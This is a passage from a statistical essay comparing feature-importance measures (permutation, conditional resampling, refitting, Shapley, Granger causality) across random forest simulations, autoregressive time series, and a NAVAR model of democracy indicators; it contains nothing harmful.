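By 2008, researchers were proposing random forest importance scores as a way to screen genes, and simulations had begun to suggest that the scores favoured correlated inputs. To find out why, Strobl and colleagues generated outcomes from a linear formula with 12 normal inputs, each with variance 1. The first four inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the rest were independent. $X_4$ was one of the four correlated inputs, but its coefficient was zero.

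The first numerical column below gives their coefficients. The other columns come from applying the previous section's algebra to the design, assuming the model has learned the formula exactly.

| Input | Coefficient | Correlation with the outcome | Permutation importance | Loss from refitting without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $X_2$ (correlated) | 5 | 0.82 | 50 | 3.3 |
| $X_3$ (correlated) | 2 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.5 |
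| $X_4$ (correlated) | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | −5 | −0.36 | 50 | 25 |
| $X_7$ | −2 | −0.15 | 8 | 4 |
| $X_8$ to $X_{12}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the first split of a tree, only a predictor's correlation with the outcome matters, and this correlation is more than twice as strong for $X_4$ as for $X_5$. When the forests had several candidates per node, their first splits used $X_3$ and $X_4$ less often than $X_1$ and $X_2$, but more often than $X_5$ and $X_6$. Over all splits this advantage shrank, because $X_4$ has little left to explain in a branch that has already split on $X_1$. It did not disappear, and the trees still used $X_4$ more than $X_8$, which also has a coefficient of zero.

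Permutation importance, computed for each tree on the cases outside its training sample, greatly overstated the importance of all the correlated inputs relative to their coefficients. The distortion was worst when there were few candidate inputs at each node, because the candidates then often included no stronger predictor than $X_4$.

Strobl and colleagues give a second reason for the high scores. Shuffling $X_4$ breaks its links with $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ as well as its link with the outcome, so a positive score could come from either. Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022), in *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, describe the same ambiguity. But correlation between inputs can raise the score only if the forest has used $X_4$ in its splits. If a model ignores $X_4$, shuffling it changes no predictions, whatever its correlations, which is why the table has a zero there.

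### When noise inputs rank first

More candidates per node would solve the problem in the example with two binary inputs, but they don't always solve it. Fröhlich and colleagues built a case in which noise inputs, which have no effect of their own, score higher than the real ones even when every input is a candidate at every node. The outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ plus random error, and three further normally distributed inputs are noise. They trained a forest on 1,000 cases and repeated this 1,000 times for each of three correlation patterns. With independent inputs, or with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, $X_1$ and $X_2$ had the highest impurity scores. When the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ was only 0.5 and all the others stayed at 0.8, the three noise inputs had the highest scores.

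A noise input is a better first split than $X_1$ because it has a higher covariance with the outcome. Each noise input has covariance 0.8 with $X_1$ and 0.8 with $X_2$, which adds up to 1.6. $X_1$ has covariance 1 with itself and 0.5 with $X_2$, which adds up to 1.5. If the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ were 0.8, the total for $X_1$ would be 1.8, and $X_1$ would be the better first split.

Their main simulation has up to 100 inputs and 250 data sets per setting. In one setting, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.4, a noise input $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.8 with each, and the outcome is again $X_1 + X_2$ plus a little error. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every real input ranks above every noise input. With 100 continuous inputs, the ordinary forest averaged 0.417 on both 500 and 5,000 cases. When straight lines join the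 points of the curve, 0.417 is the area for a ranking with $X_3$ first and the two real inputs second and third. The forest apparently produced that ranking in nearly every run at both sample sizes.

It still predicted well. With 5,000 cases, its $R^2$ (the share of outcome variance explained) was 0.885 on new data, close to the maximum of about 0.91 that the random error allows. When the test inputs kept their individual distributions but were independent of each other, $R^2$ fell to 0.445.

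Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the cases at each node before evaluating an input's splits, so that the input is roughly uncorrelated with the others. With 5,000 cases, this raised the area under the curve from 0.417 to 0.656 for continuous inputs, and to 0.999 for inputs with three possible values, while accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same. Much of the problem therefore arises when the algorithm searches for splits.

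Whether the original ranking was wrong depends on what the analyst wanted from it. Someone who can measure only one input should choose $X_3$, because it alone accounts for about 91% of the variance of $X_1 + X_2$, against 70% for $X_1$. But $X_3$ is also the input that can be dropped without losing accuracy if the other two remain. A letter on random forest terminology, *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, calls high scores for such inputs "not outright wrong", but warns that people used to regression coefficients may not expect them.

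### Shuffled cases that never occur

Permutation importance also tests a trained forest on combinations of inputs that do not occur in the data. If a data set records both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men, and the score depends on what the model predicts for them. Hooker and Mentch, who give this example, argue that such predictions account for much of the method's bias towards correlated inputs.

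Shuffling numerical inputs also produces many unrealistic combinations, though they are less absurd. If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.32. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 real cases have a difference more than three times that size, but about half do after one input is shuffled.

A linear model extends its straight line to the new pairs of values that shuffling creates, which does no harm if the line is right. A forest has to reuse outcomes from training cases. Hooker and Mentch show the effect with an outcome that depends only on $x_1$ and an irrelevant input $x_2$ that has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The training cases form a diagonal band, with none in the corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. A leaf that covers this corner must therefore include cases from the band. In some trees these come from the low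 end and the prediction is low, while in others they come from the high end and the prediction is high. The average across trees rises with $x_2$, so shuffling $x_2$ changes the forecast and raises the error.

Neural networks failed differently in the same experiment. Networks trained on the same kind of data made widely different predictions in the corners of the input space that had no data, which also inflated permutation importance. For both types of model, the score mixes the input's effect with the model's error in regions where nobody would use the model.

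The added error can change how inputs rank. In a simulation with ten inputs and 2,000 cases, Hooker and Mentch gave five inputs a coefficient of 1 and made two of them strongly correlated. In forests and neural networks, the correlated two ranked above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. With least squares, the order was correct. In a variant of the design, larger samples of up to 5,000 cases reduced the overstatement of the correlated inputs' importance but did not remove it at high correlations.

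They also trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values in the trained forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled values. A screen based on the first score might have kept temperature rather than the year. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues also blame extrapolation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), and two of their three proposed replacements use conditional draws or synthetic copies of the inputs.

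### Conditional resampling step by step

Conditional resampling is meant to avoid these impossible cases. A common version for a numerical input $j$ runs as follows.

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep the rest as test cases.
2. Train a second model to predict input $j$ from the other inputs.
3. For each test case, subtract this prediction from the actual value of input $j$. The remainder is the part that the other inputs did not predict.
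4. Shuffle the remainders across the test cases, and add each one to the prediction for its new case.
5. Run the original model on the altered cases and measure how much the loss has risen. Repeat the shuffle and average the results.

If thermometer B reads 17 °C and the second model predicts 17.1 °C for A, adding a remainder of −0.2 °C from another hour gives A a replacement value of 16.9 °C.

The procedure assumes that remainders are interchangeable. If A is less reliable in cold weather, a remainder from a warm hour will usually be too small for a cold one. If the second model misses part of the dependence between inputs, the remainders still contain shared information, so shuffling them recreates some of the implausible pairs. Categorical inputs need a different second step, such as a logistic regression that estimates the probability of each category.

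An input that adds nothing given the others is partly protected against these errors. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) cites a result that either a good main model or a good second model is enough to detect such an input. A good main model ignores the input, so the replacement values hardly matter. With a good second model, the replacements give the main model as much information about the outcome as the original values did.

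Blesch and colleagues compared the two kinds of shuffling in a forest where one variable, $C$, influences both another input, $X$, and the outcome. Across 1,000 data sets of 200 cases each, ordinary permutation gave $X$ a positive score, but their conditional test did not. This test replaces the values of $X$ with knockoffs, synthetic copies that keep the correlations among the inputs but carry no extra information about the outcome.

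The method that Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2008 uses the forest's own splits, so it needs no second model. For each tree, it takes every split threshold on the inputs whose correlation with input $j$ is at least 0.2, extends these thresholds into a grid, and shuffles input $j$ only among cases in the same cell. In their simulation, this lowered the scores of $X_3$ and $X_4$, though both remained somewhat too high. $X_1$ and $X_2$ scored almost the same as $X_5$ and $X_6$.

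They counted that near tie as a success, since all four coefficients have size 5. But it fails by the standard of refitting, because refitting without $X_5$ increases the prediction error more than seven times as much as refitting without $X_1$. Exact conditional resampling in the true model would give the same ratio. The grid was probably too coarse to hold the correlated inputs fixed.

A later simulation, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, got a different result with larger trees. With three or eight candidates per node, the conditional score favoured strong uncorrelated inputs over equally strong correlated ones. According to the paper, neither this pattern nor the opposite one from ordinary permutation matches the model that generated the data. But refitting would also favour uncorrelated inputs, and this advantage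 may have appeared here because larger trees give a finer grid. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later made the correlation threshold an explicit setting that moves the score towards one notion of importance or the other.

On real data, the change in ranking can be modest. Strobl and colleagues applied their method to 310 amino acid sequences with 104 inputs, predicting whether each sequence binds. Polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th in importance, passing two properties of the eighth position that were correlated with influential inputs. Those two properties swapped 8th and 9th place.

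### Refitting in practice

Refitting the forest without an input requires neither invented cases nor a model of that input, but testing each of those 104 inputs would take 105 forests (one with all the inputs and one without each), or 1,050 with ten random seeds. Blesch and colleagues also object that the refitted forest is an entirely different model, which makes comparison awkward. That objection is fair if the goal is to explain the original forest, but someone deciding whether to stop collecting an input would have to use the refitted forest anyway if they stopped.

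The comparison also contains the errors of two trained models. Paillard and colleagues define the excess risk $\mathcal{E}(f)$ as the expected loss of a model $f$ minus that of the best possible predictor. Applied to both models, their result gives

$$\text{estimated loss} - \text{true loss} = \mathcal{E}(\hat f_{-j}) - \mathcal{E}(\hat f) + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

where the last term is noise from the finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of the number of cases $n$. Suppose the true loss from dropping an input is 0.01, the full model has an excess risk of 0.05, and the smaller model has one of 0.03. The estimate is then −0.01, and dropping a useful input seems to improve the forecast.

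Earlier theory assumed that excess risk shrinks fast enough to ignore, which requires the prediction error to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible models reach this rate. For large neural networks with $d$ inputs, they cite rates slower than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With ten inputs, halving the error would take 4,096 times as much data even at the rate $n^{-1/12}$, although the error may fall faster if the data have simpler structure.

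This is why they average the predictions of several models before measuring importance. Suppose one model predicts 1 unit too high and another 1 unit too low. Each has an excess squared error of 1, so averaging their losses gives 1, but their average prediction has no error. The errors of real models don't cancel completely, but for squared error, the averaged prediction always has a lower excess risk than the models have on average, provided that they differ. This requires several training runs for every input removed.

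Testing is hardest when removing an input causes no true loss, which is what an analyst hopes to establish before dropping it. A t-test divides the average difference in loss between the two models by its standard error. If the input adds nothing, the two models approach the same predictions as the data grow, so the differences and their variance both shrink towards zero. The ratio then may not follow the distribution that the test assumes. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe two existing repairs. One fits the smaller model on independent data, which restores the variance but makes real effects much harder to detect. The other artificially increases the variance, which makes the test more conservative.

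The paper's own method, semi-knockoffs, avoids refitting the main model. For every case, it creates two replacement values for input $j$, one predicted from the other inputs and one predicted from the other inputs and the outcome. It adds a shuffled residual to each prediction, as in conditional resampling. If input $j$ adds no information about the outcome beyond the other inputs, the outcome does not help to predict $j$, so the two replacements have the same distribution and each is equally likely to give the larger loss. If input $j$ does add information, the second replacement retains some of it and tends to give the smaller loss. A sign test or a Wilcoxon test on the paired losses gives a p-value.

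Since both values are artificial, the test does not need separate held-out cases, which matters in small samples. The p-values are exactly valid if the two prediction rules are known. In practice the analyst has to estimate these rules, and validity then depends on approximation results and partly on a conjecture.

Even a perfect test of this kind shows only whether the loss is zero, so anyone deciding whether to stop measuring an input needs an estimate of the loss as well as a p-value.

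### Removing groups of inputs

Even if every test worked perfectly, a screen that drops every input with a refitting loss of zero would drop both thermometers. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that importance should be zero exactly when an input adds nothing given the others. They assume there are no exact copies, and suggest filtering them out or choosing one representative beforehand. Near copies satisfy this assumption but cause almost the same problem. Blesch and colleagues advise leaving out several inputs at a time when the data contain groups of inputs like these.

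Magnitude scores can also understate the importance of a group of correlated inputs. Bosschieter and colleagues work with explainable boosting machines, additive models built from small trees, which divide a shared signal evenly among highly correlated inputs. If ten inputs carry one signal, each gets about a tenth of its effect, and all ten can rank below a single unrelated input with a fifth of that effect. An analyst who keeps only the top-ranked inputs would then lose the strongest signal in the data.

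Their remedy is to add up the contributions of a group $G$ in each case before taking the absolute value:

$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij})\Big|$$

The analyst can choose the groups after training, let them overlap, and compute the score without refitting. In a synthetic data set of a million cases with two identical inputs, the pair scored about twice as high as either input alone.

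Bosschieter and colleagues used this score on two medical data sets. In the first, the model identifies negative valence, a depressive symptom, from measurements of brain networks and from groups of inputs on sleep, traumatic experiences, biography and social support. The second has more than 100,000 samples and concerns mortality after total hip replacement. Its groups cover social determinants of health, meaning the environmental, economic and social conditions of a patient's community. They conclude that in both cases the group scores gave a more accurate view than single inputs. A ranking of single inputs misses the joint signal in such data, because related measurements can share it so finely that none stands out.

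The group score still measures magnitude, and another of their synthetic cases shows how it can mislead. The outcome depends on which of two highly correlated inputs is larger. The two contributions have opposite signs and usually nearly cancel, so the pair scores lower than either input alone. Yet these are the model's only inputs, so its almost perfect predictions depend entirely on them.

For the same reason, a high score for the sleep group would not show that a model of depressive symptoms needs the sleep data, since the inputs on trauma or social support might supply much of the same information. To find out, the analyst would have to refit the model without any of the sleep inputs. Refitting once per group takes far less computation than refitting once per input, but the result depends on how the analyst groups the inputs. If another group contains a close substitute for the sleep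 data, the drop in predictive performance will look small until both groups are removed together.

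## Persistent time series and the importance of lagged values

Forecasters can rarely avoid correlated inputs, because time-series models usually take lags of the series as inputs, and neighbouring lags of a persistent series are nearly equal. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, describe many economic series as smooth, with changes that are small compared with the current level. They note that one more observation of such a series adds very little information, and that a forecast of "no change" is often adequate.

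### The last value of an autoregression

The simplest persistent series is a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$y_t = 0.95\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t) = 1$$

The noise is independent of the past, so the variance $V$ of the series satisfies $V = 0.9025\,V + 1$, which gives $V = 10.26$. The best forecast is $0.95\,y_{t-1}$, with a mean squared error of 1. This forecast uses only the last value, whose contribution has variance $0.9025 \times 10.26 = 9.26$.

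Now suppose the last value arrives too late to use. Substituting the equation into itself shows what earlier values can still predict:

$$y_t = 0.9025\,y_{t-2} + 0.95\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A model refitted on earlier values puts a coefficient of 0.9025 on the second lag. It misses only $0.95\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$, the effect of the most recent shock, so the squared error rises by 0.90. By the variance split from the two-input example, 0.90 of the contribution's variance of 9.26 is irreplaceable and the other 8.35, about 90%, is replaceable.

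If the coefficient is $\phi$ instead of 0.95, the contribution variance is $\phi^2/(1-\phi^2)$ and the refitting loss is $\phi^2$. As $\phi$ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit, but the loss never exceeds the noise variance of 1. At $\phi = 0.99$, the variance is 49.3 and the loss is 0.98. The more persistent the series, the more a magnitude score overstates the need for the latest value.

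### Removing one lag or the whole history

If the last value is available, the best model for this series ignores every older one. Refitting without each lag in turn therefore gives losses that add up to just 0.90, all of it from removing the last value. Removing several recent lags together gives a much larger loss, 3.71 without the latest five values and 8.07 without the latest twenty. Without any past values, the best forecast is the long-run average, and the loss is 9.26.

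That last figure assumes that nothing else carries the information. Suppose a second agency publishes an indicator equal to $y_t$ plus independent noise of variance 0.5. As long as the past of $y$ is available, the indicator adds nothing, so the best model gives it no weight and the last value of $y$ keeps its score of 9.26. If the whole history of $y$ is unavailable, the indicator can replace it. A reading with noise variance 0.5 reduces the uncertainty about a quantity with variance $v$ to $0.5v/(v+0.5)$. For $y_{t-1}$ this is 0.477, and multiplying by 0.9025 gives a loss of 0.43. Older values of the indicator help average out its noise and reduce the loss to 0.33.

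| Removed | Still available | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Last value of $y$ | Older values of $y$ | 0.90 |
| Last value of $y$ | Older values of $y$ and the second indicator | 0.30 |
| All past values of $y$ | Nothing | 9.26 |
| All past values of $y$ | Last value of the second indicator | 0.43 |
| All past values of $y$ | All past values of the second indicator | 0.33 |

All five rows start from the same model with the same contribution, so whether the past is important depends on which inputs remain.

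The same dependence affects the scores of inputs other than lags. In *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags*, Bicen and Hammad (2026) forecast hourly day-ahead electricity prices in Houston with boosted decision trees, training on 2014 to 2023 and testing on 2024. One model used electricity demand, weather and the calendar, and a second also used prices from one day to two weeks earlier. In normal conditions, adding the earlier prices cut the test error from 14.1 to 6.39, so the other inputs were poor substitutes for them.

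Adding the price lags also reduced the other inputs' shares of total permutation importance, by 68% for demand, 43% for weather and 58% for the calendar. Bicen and Hammad explain that a past price already summarises the demand, weather and calendar effects that produced it. But part of the fall occurs because the shares must add up to one. If the price lags took 60% of the total and no other raw score changed, every other share would fall by 60%. The falls were unequal, so the relative importance of the other inputs did change, but only refitting the second model without the demand data would show whether it needs them. In the 112 hours with price spikes, the shares of demand and weather rose instead, and the price lags made the forecasts worse.

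### Granger's criterion

The economist Clive Granger built a definition of causality on this kind of comparison. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, says that a series $Y$ causes a series $X$ if

$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y)$$

where $U$ is all the information available before the present step, $U - Y$ is the same information without the past of $Y$, and $\sigma^2$ is the smallest error variance that any unbiased forecast of $X$ can reach. Each side has its own best predictor. The criterion is therefore an early necessity test, and it amounts to removing a whole series and refitting.

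Nobody has all available information, so Granger restricts the definition to a chosen set of series and, in practice, to linear predictors. With two series, the test is whether adding the past of $Y$ improves a forecast of $X$ that already uses the past of $X$. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) describes the version for many series, in which the baseline forecast also uses the past of all the others.

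Granger saw that whether one series causes another depends on which other series are included. In one of his examples, a hidden series $A$ drives $X$ one step later, and $Y$ and $Z$ are two equally noisy measurements of $A$. Either measurement causes $X$ if the other is left out. Granger writes that neither does when both are included, although their sum would. That claim is exactly true only if $Y$ and $Z$ are identical. If $A$ is unpredictable and all the variances are 1, removing one measurement raises the squared error by 1/6 and removing both raises it by 2/3, so both cause $X$ by his definition.

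Granger also considers a perfectly predictable series, $X_t = bt$, alongside $Y_t = c(t+1)$. The last value of either series gives $X_t$ exactly, so he sees no way to decide whether $Y$ is a cause. This is the problem of exact duplicates again, in the case where the series are most persistent. He mentions the question of whether the past of $X$ causes its present, but leaves it aside because it needs new concepts.

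Adding inputs to a least-squares model never worsens its fit to the training data, so a better fit there is weak evidence that the inputs help prediction. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argue that tests of the criterion should rely mainly on forecasts outside the training sample. With this approach, they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption, but found some evidence that consumption may cause advertising. It also matters whether the model is refitted without the series being tested. The method in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (Bussmann, Nys and Latré, 2020) skips refitting and ignores that series' contribution in the trained model. In the autoregression above, this would raise the mean squared error by 9.26 whatever other series were available.

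### How slow series come to look informative

Two persistent series can seem related even when they are independent. Granger and Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks, which are autoregressions with a coefficient of 1, and regressed one on the other. With 50 observations per series, the relation was significant at the usual 5% level about three quarters of the time. A random walk can drift in one direction for a long stretch, so two of them will often move in the same direction or in opposite directions for much of the sample. The test treats the 50 observations as independent evidence, although they carry only about as much information as a few independent observations would.

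More data does not solve this, even for series that always return to their average. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, found a false relation in about 52% of regressions between independent autoregressions with coefficient 0.9, and the rate was almost the same with 100 observations as with 10,000. They prove that in large samples the t-statistic has variance

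$$\frac{1+\theta_x\theta_y}{1-\theta_x\theta_y}$$

instead of 1, where $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ are the two coefficients. At 0.95 this is 19.5, which implies a false relation about 66% of the time. The estimated slope does shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but the reported standard error shrinks with it and stays too small.

These regressions leave out the target's own past, which Granger's criterion includes. Granger and colleagues recommend adding it because the remaining error is then no longer persistent. Even with the target's past included, the standard test of the criterion often finds links between independent series when at least one is a random walk or otherwise lacks a stable average, as He and Maekawa (2001) show in *On spurious Granger causality*. *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* makes the test robust to the persistence of the predictor by adding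 one extra lag to the regression without testing its coefficient.

A real common trend creates a different problem, which more data does not remove. Suppose two indicators each equal the series $y$ from the autoregression plus their own noise of variance 0.5, and neither affects the other. The second indicator's past alone predicts the first with an error variance of 1.83, against a total variance of 10.76, so it seems to explain 83% of the variation. But the first indicator's own past predicts it equally well. Using both histories lowers the error variance to 1.69, because two noisy readings estimate the trend more accurately than one.

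The second indicator therefore passes Granger's test by a margin of 0.14 without influencing the first. The margin would be zero if the inputs included the past of $y$. Granger calls this spurious causality and attributes it to the missing third series.

Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling*, work out when measurement noise can make one series falsely appear to help predict another. If the target is measured with noise, its recorded past loses some predictive information, and a related series that would add nothing to the noise-free past will generally seem to help. Noise in the other series alone cannot create a false link, and independent series remain uninformative either way. The distortion is small when the noise is small. For persistent series, then, a small gain over the target's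 own past may only reflect imperfect measurement of that past.

### Auto-relevance and partial auto-relevance

Granger's criterion removes whole series. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) proposes two measures for single lags, which work with any trained model that forecasts a series from its own last $p$ values. The first, auto-relevance, applies the ghost-variable method of Delicado and Peña to lags. A linear regression predicts the value at lag $h$ from the other $p-1$ lags, and this prediction replaces the real value in the trained model's input. The auto-relevance of lag $h$ is the resulting rise in squared error on test data. (A variant measures the average squared change in the forecast instead.) In the first-order autoregression, auto-relevance is 0.90 for the last value and zero for every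 other lag, the same as the refitting losses.

Partial auto-relevance is a Shapley value for the reduction in squared error. It replaces absent lags with predictions and scales the results to add up to one.

The names suggest a parallel with two older tools, the autocorrelation and the partial autocorrelation. The autocorrelation at lag $h$ is the correlation between $y_t$ and $y_{t-h}$, and the partial autocorrelation is the correlation that remains after accounting for the lags in between. In the first-order autoregression, the autocorrelations at the first two lags are 0.95 and 0.90, while the partial autocorrelations are 0.95 and 0.

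Auto-relevance is also zero at the second lag, so it behaves like the *partial* autocorrelation. Partial auto-relevance is closer to the ordinary autocorrelation. In a model with two lags, it gives 55% of the credit to the first and 45% to the second, because the second lag would be very useful if the first were absent. Cardenas and colleagues chose "partial" because the Shapley value covers all subsets of lags, but the measure they gave that name is the one less like the partial autocorrelation. Delicado and Peña had already linked ghost variables to partial correlations, and permutation to ordinary ones.

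Auto-relevance and partial autocorrelation do not match exactly. In their main simulation, Cardenas and colleagues generated 1,000 values from a third-order autoregression with coefficients 0.4, 0 and −0.5, so the second lag has no direct effect. At that lag, the autocorrelation is about −0.04 and the partial autocorrelation is about −0.27. The partial autocorrelation is not zero because it accounts for the first lag but not the third. Auto-relevance accounts for both, so it would be exactly zero with the true model.

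Their estimates came out as expected. With an automatically chosen linear model, auto-relevance was clearly above zero at lags 1 and 3 and close to zero at lag 2. Partial auto-relevance was also largest at lags 1 and 3, with small values elsewhere. When they trained a neural network with two LSTM layers, which read a sequence step by step, on the same data, both measures were again far higher at lags 1 and 3 than at the other lags. For these results, they filled in absent lags with the model's own one-step forecasts. Regression on the other lags gave similar results in the simple linear cases. Cardenas and colleagues warn that a poor forecasting model would produce poor replacements and misleading scores.

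The simulated series is an easy test because it is not very persistent. Its first autocorrelation is only 0.42, and in a model with three lags about three quarters of each contribution is irreplaceable. A magnitude score would also have picked out lags 1 and 3. The two new measures hardly differ here either, since an ideal calculation of partial auto-relevance gives the second lag just 4% of the total. The real airline passenger numbers were differenced between successive months and between successive years before fitting, which removes most of the persistence. Neither measure has been tested much on a strongly persistent series.

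*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) extends the Shapley approach to several series, treating each lag of each series as a separate input and replacing absent values with the training average. If a model divides its weight equally between two identical lags, masking either one raises the error by only a quarter as much as masking both. Scores from removing one lag at a time therefore add up to half of the total increase, while the Shapley values add up to all of it. Across weather, electricity and exchange-rate data, rankings based on Shapley values also better identified the values whose masking would most hurt the forecast in new cases.

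That test keeps the trained model fixed and fills in the same averages, so it measures how much the model relies on a lag rather than whether a predictor needs it. For the first-order autoregression, this version of the Shapley value gives the last value the entire 9.26 and the second lag nothing, the same as the magnitude score. Filling in absent lags from their neighbours instead changes the split to 55% and 45%.

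## Democracy indicators in 139 countries: contribution scores against forecast tests

Democracy indicators are persistent because a country's institutions usually change slowly, and correlated because indicators of related institutions tend to rise and fall together. In April 2026, Kuskova and colleagues used a panel of these indicators to compare a magnitude score with a test that deletes one contribution and measures the loss in forecast accuracy. They found that the two disagree in their main example and concluded that a high score does not show that a forecast needs the input. That conclusion is right, but their test cannot show whether the forecast needs the input either, because it never refits the model.

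### NAVAR and its causal score

The model in the study is a neural additive vector autoregression, or NAVAR, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2020. A vector autoregression forecasts several series at once from the past values of all of them. The ordinary version is linear. NAVAR replaces the linear terms with small neural networks but still adds them up:

$$\hat{y}_{i,t} = \beta_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_{ij}(y_{j,t-1}, \dots, y_{j,t-K})$$

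Here $f_{ij}$ is the contribution of source series $j$ to the forecast of target series $i$, and $K$ is the number of lags. Each source has its own network, which receives only that series' past and has one output for each target. The model therefore cannot represent interactions between series, but it is exactly additive, so dividing the forecast among the sources requires no separate rule.

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute contributions to each target. The penalty pushes weak contributions towards zero, which leaves fewer links between series. It does not determine how two copies of the same series should share an effect because, as with the lasso, the penalty is the same for every split with matching signs.

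The "causal score" of a link is the standard deviation of its contribution $f_{ij}$ over time. If series $j$ does not help to forecast series $i$, $f_{ij}$ should be constant and the score zero. Bussmann and colleagues standardise every series before training so that the scores are comparable. The score measures only the magnitude of a contribution, so links with nearly equal scores can have quite different response curves.

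Bussmann and colleagues tested the score on benchmarks with known true links, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The basic version of NAVAR reached 0.86 to 0.89 on simulated nonlinear series and 0.59 to 0.70 on simulated gene networks. These benchmarks test whether the score can detect a link, but not whether a forecaster could do without it.

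### The forecast-necessity test

Kuskova and colleagues used 16 indicators from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. The indicators include suffrage, freedom of expression and judicial constraints on the executive, and the data cover 139 countries from 1990 to 2024. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026), a companion paper on the same panel, reports strong persistence and correlations above 0.9 between some indicators.

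They trained one NAVAR model with eight lags on the first 30 years of data from all the countries together, and held out the last five years, 2020 to 2024. They tested a link from source $j$ to target $i$ as follows.

1. Forecast the target in every held-out country-year with the full model, and record the squared error.
2. Set the contribution $f_{ij}$ to zero, leave every other contribution as it is, and record the new squared error.
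3. Subtract the first error from the second. The result is the loss difference $d$, which is positive if the deletion made the forecast worse.
4. Test whether the average loss difference is greater than zero.

The last step uses the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard econometric method for comparing two forecasts. Its statistic is the average loss difference divided by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar d)}}$$

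The variance estimate allows for correlation between neighbouring years. Since the test is one-sided, a link passes at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 1.64. Kuskova and colleagues call such a link forecast-necessary.

Granger's criterion compares the full forecast with the best forecast that does not use the source. Here the second forecast is only the full forecast with the source's term removed.

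### The suffrage result

The main example concerns two possible sources for forecasting suffrage. Equal protection measures how equally the state protects the rights of different social groups, and equal access measures how equally those groups share political power.

| | Equal protection | Equal access |
|---|---|---|
| Causal score | 0.0056 | 0.0065 |
| Loss of the full model | 0.5766956 | 0.5766956 |
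| Loss after deletion | 0.5767076 | 0.5766984 |
| Reported mean difference | 0.0000176 | 0.0000026 |
| Diebold–Mariano statistic | 5.54 | 1.02 |
| p-value | 0.000000015 | 0.154 |

Equal access has the higher contribution score but fails the forecast test, while equal protection passes easily. The 16 indicators have 240 possible links, so about 12 could pass by chance at the 5% level even if none helped. Kuskova and colleagues therefore recommend a correction when testing every link. Equal protection would pass even with a strict correction.

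Deleting either source nevertheless makes no noticeable difference to forecast accuracy. Without the contribution of equal protection, for example, the loss rises by about 0.003%. The p-value can still be very small because the two forecasts cover the same cases and share almost all of their error, so the test can detect a tiny difference if it is consistent enough.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Subtracting the losses in the table gives 0.0000120 for equal protection, about a third less than the reported mean difference, and 0.0000028 for equal access, slightly more than reported. Rounding can't explain the gap for equal protection.

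The definition of the score also varies. The formula in the methods section sums the variances of the contributions from each lag, but the caption of the score matrix calls the entries standard deviations, as does the companion paper. The choice matters for persistent series. If eight lags make identical contributions, each with variance $v$, the variances sum to $8v$, but the total contribution has variance $64v$. If two lags make opposite contributions, the total can be close to zero while the sum of variances is large. The two suffrage scores differ by only 13%, so a change of definition could reverse their order.

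The test statistic is harder to explain. If the loss differences for the 695 held-out country-years are roughly independent, a mean of 0.0000176 and a statistic of 5.54 imply a standard deviation of about 0.00008. But a contribution with a standard deviation of 0.0056, unrelated to the forecast errors, would make the loss differences about a hundred times as variable, and the statistic would be about 0.05. Perhaps the contribution varied much less in 2020–2024 than its score suggests, or was close to zero wherever the errors were large.

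The full model's loss of 0.58 is also surprisingly high for a persistent indicator. Kuskova and colleagues standardise the indicators, so if the loss is on the same scale, always forecasting the average would give a loss of roughly 1. A few abrupt changes in suffrage could account for the high loss, or the model may forecast suffrage badly. In that case, a link that helps this model slightly might not help a better one at all.

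### What a pass means

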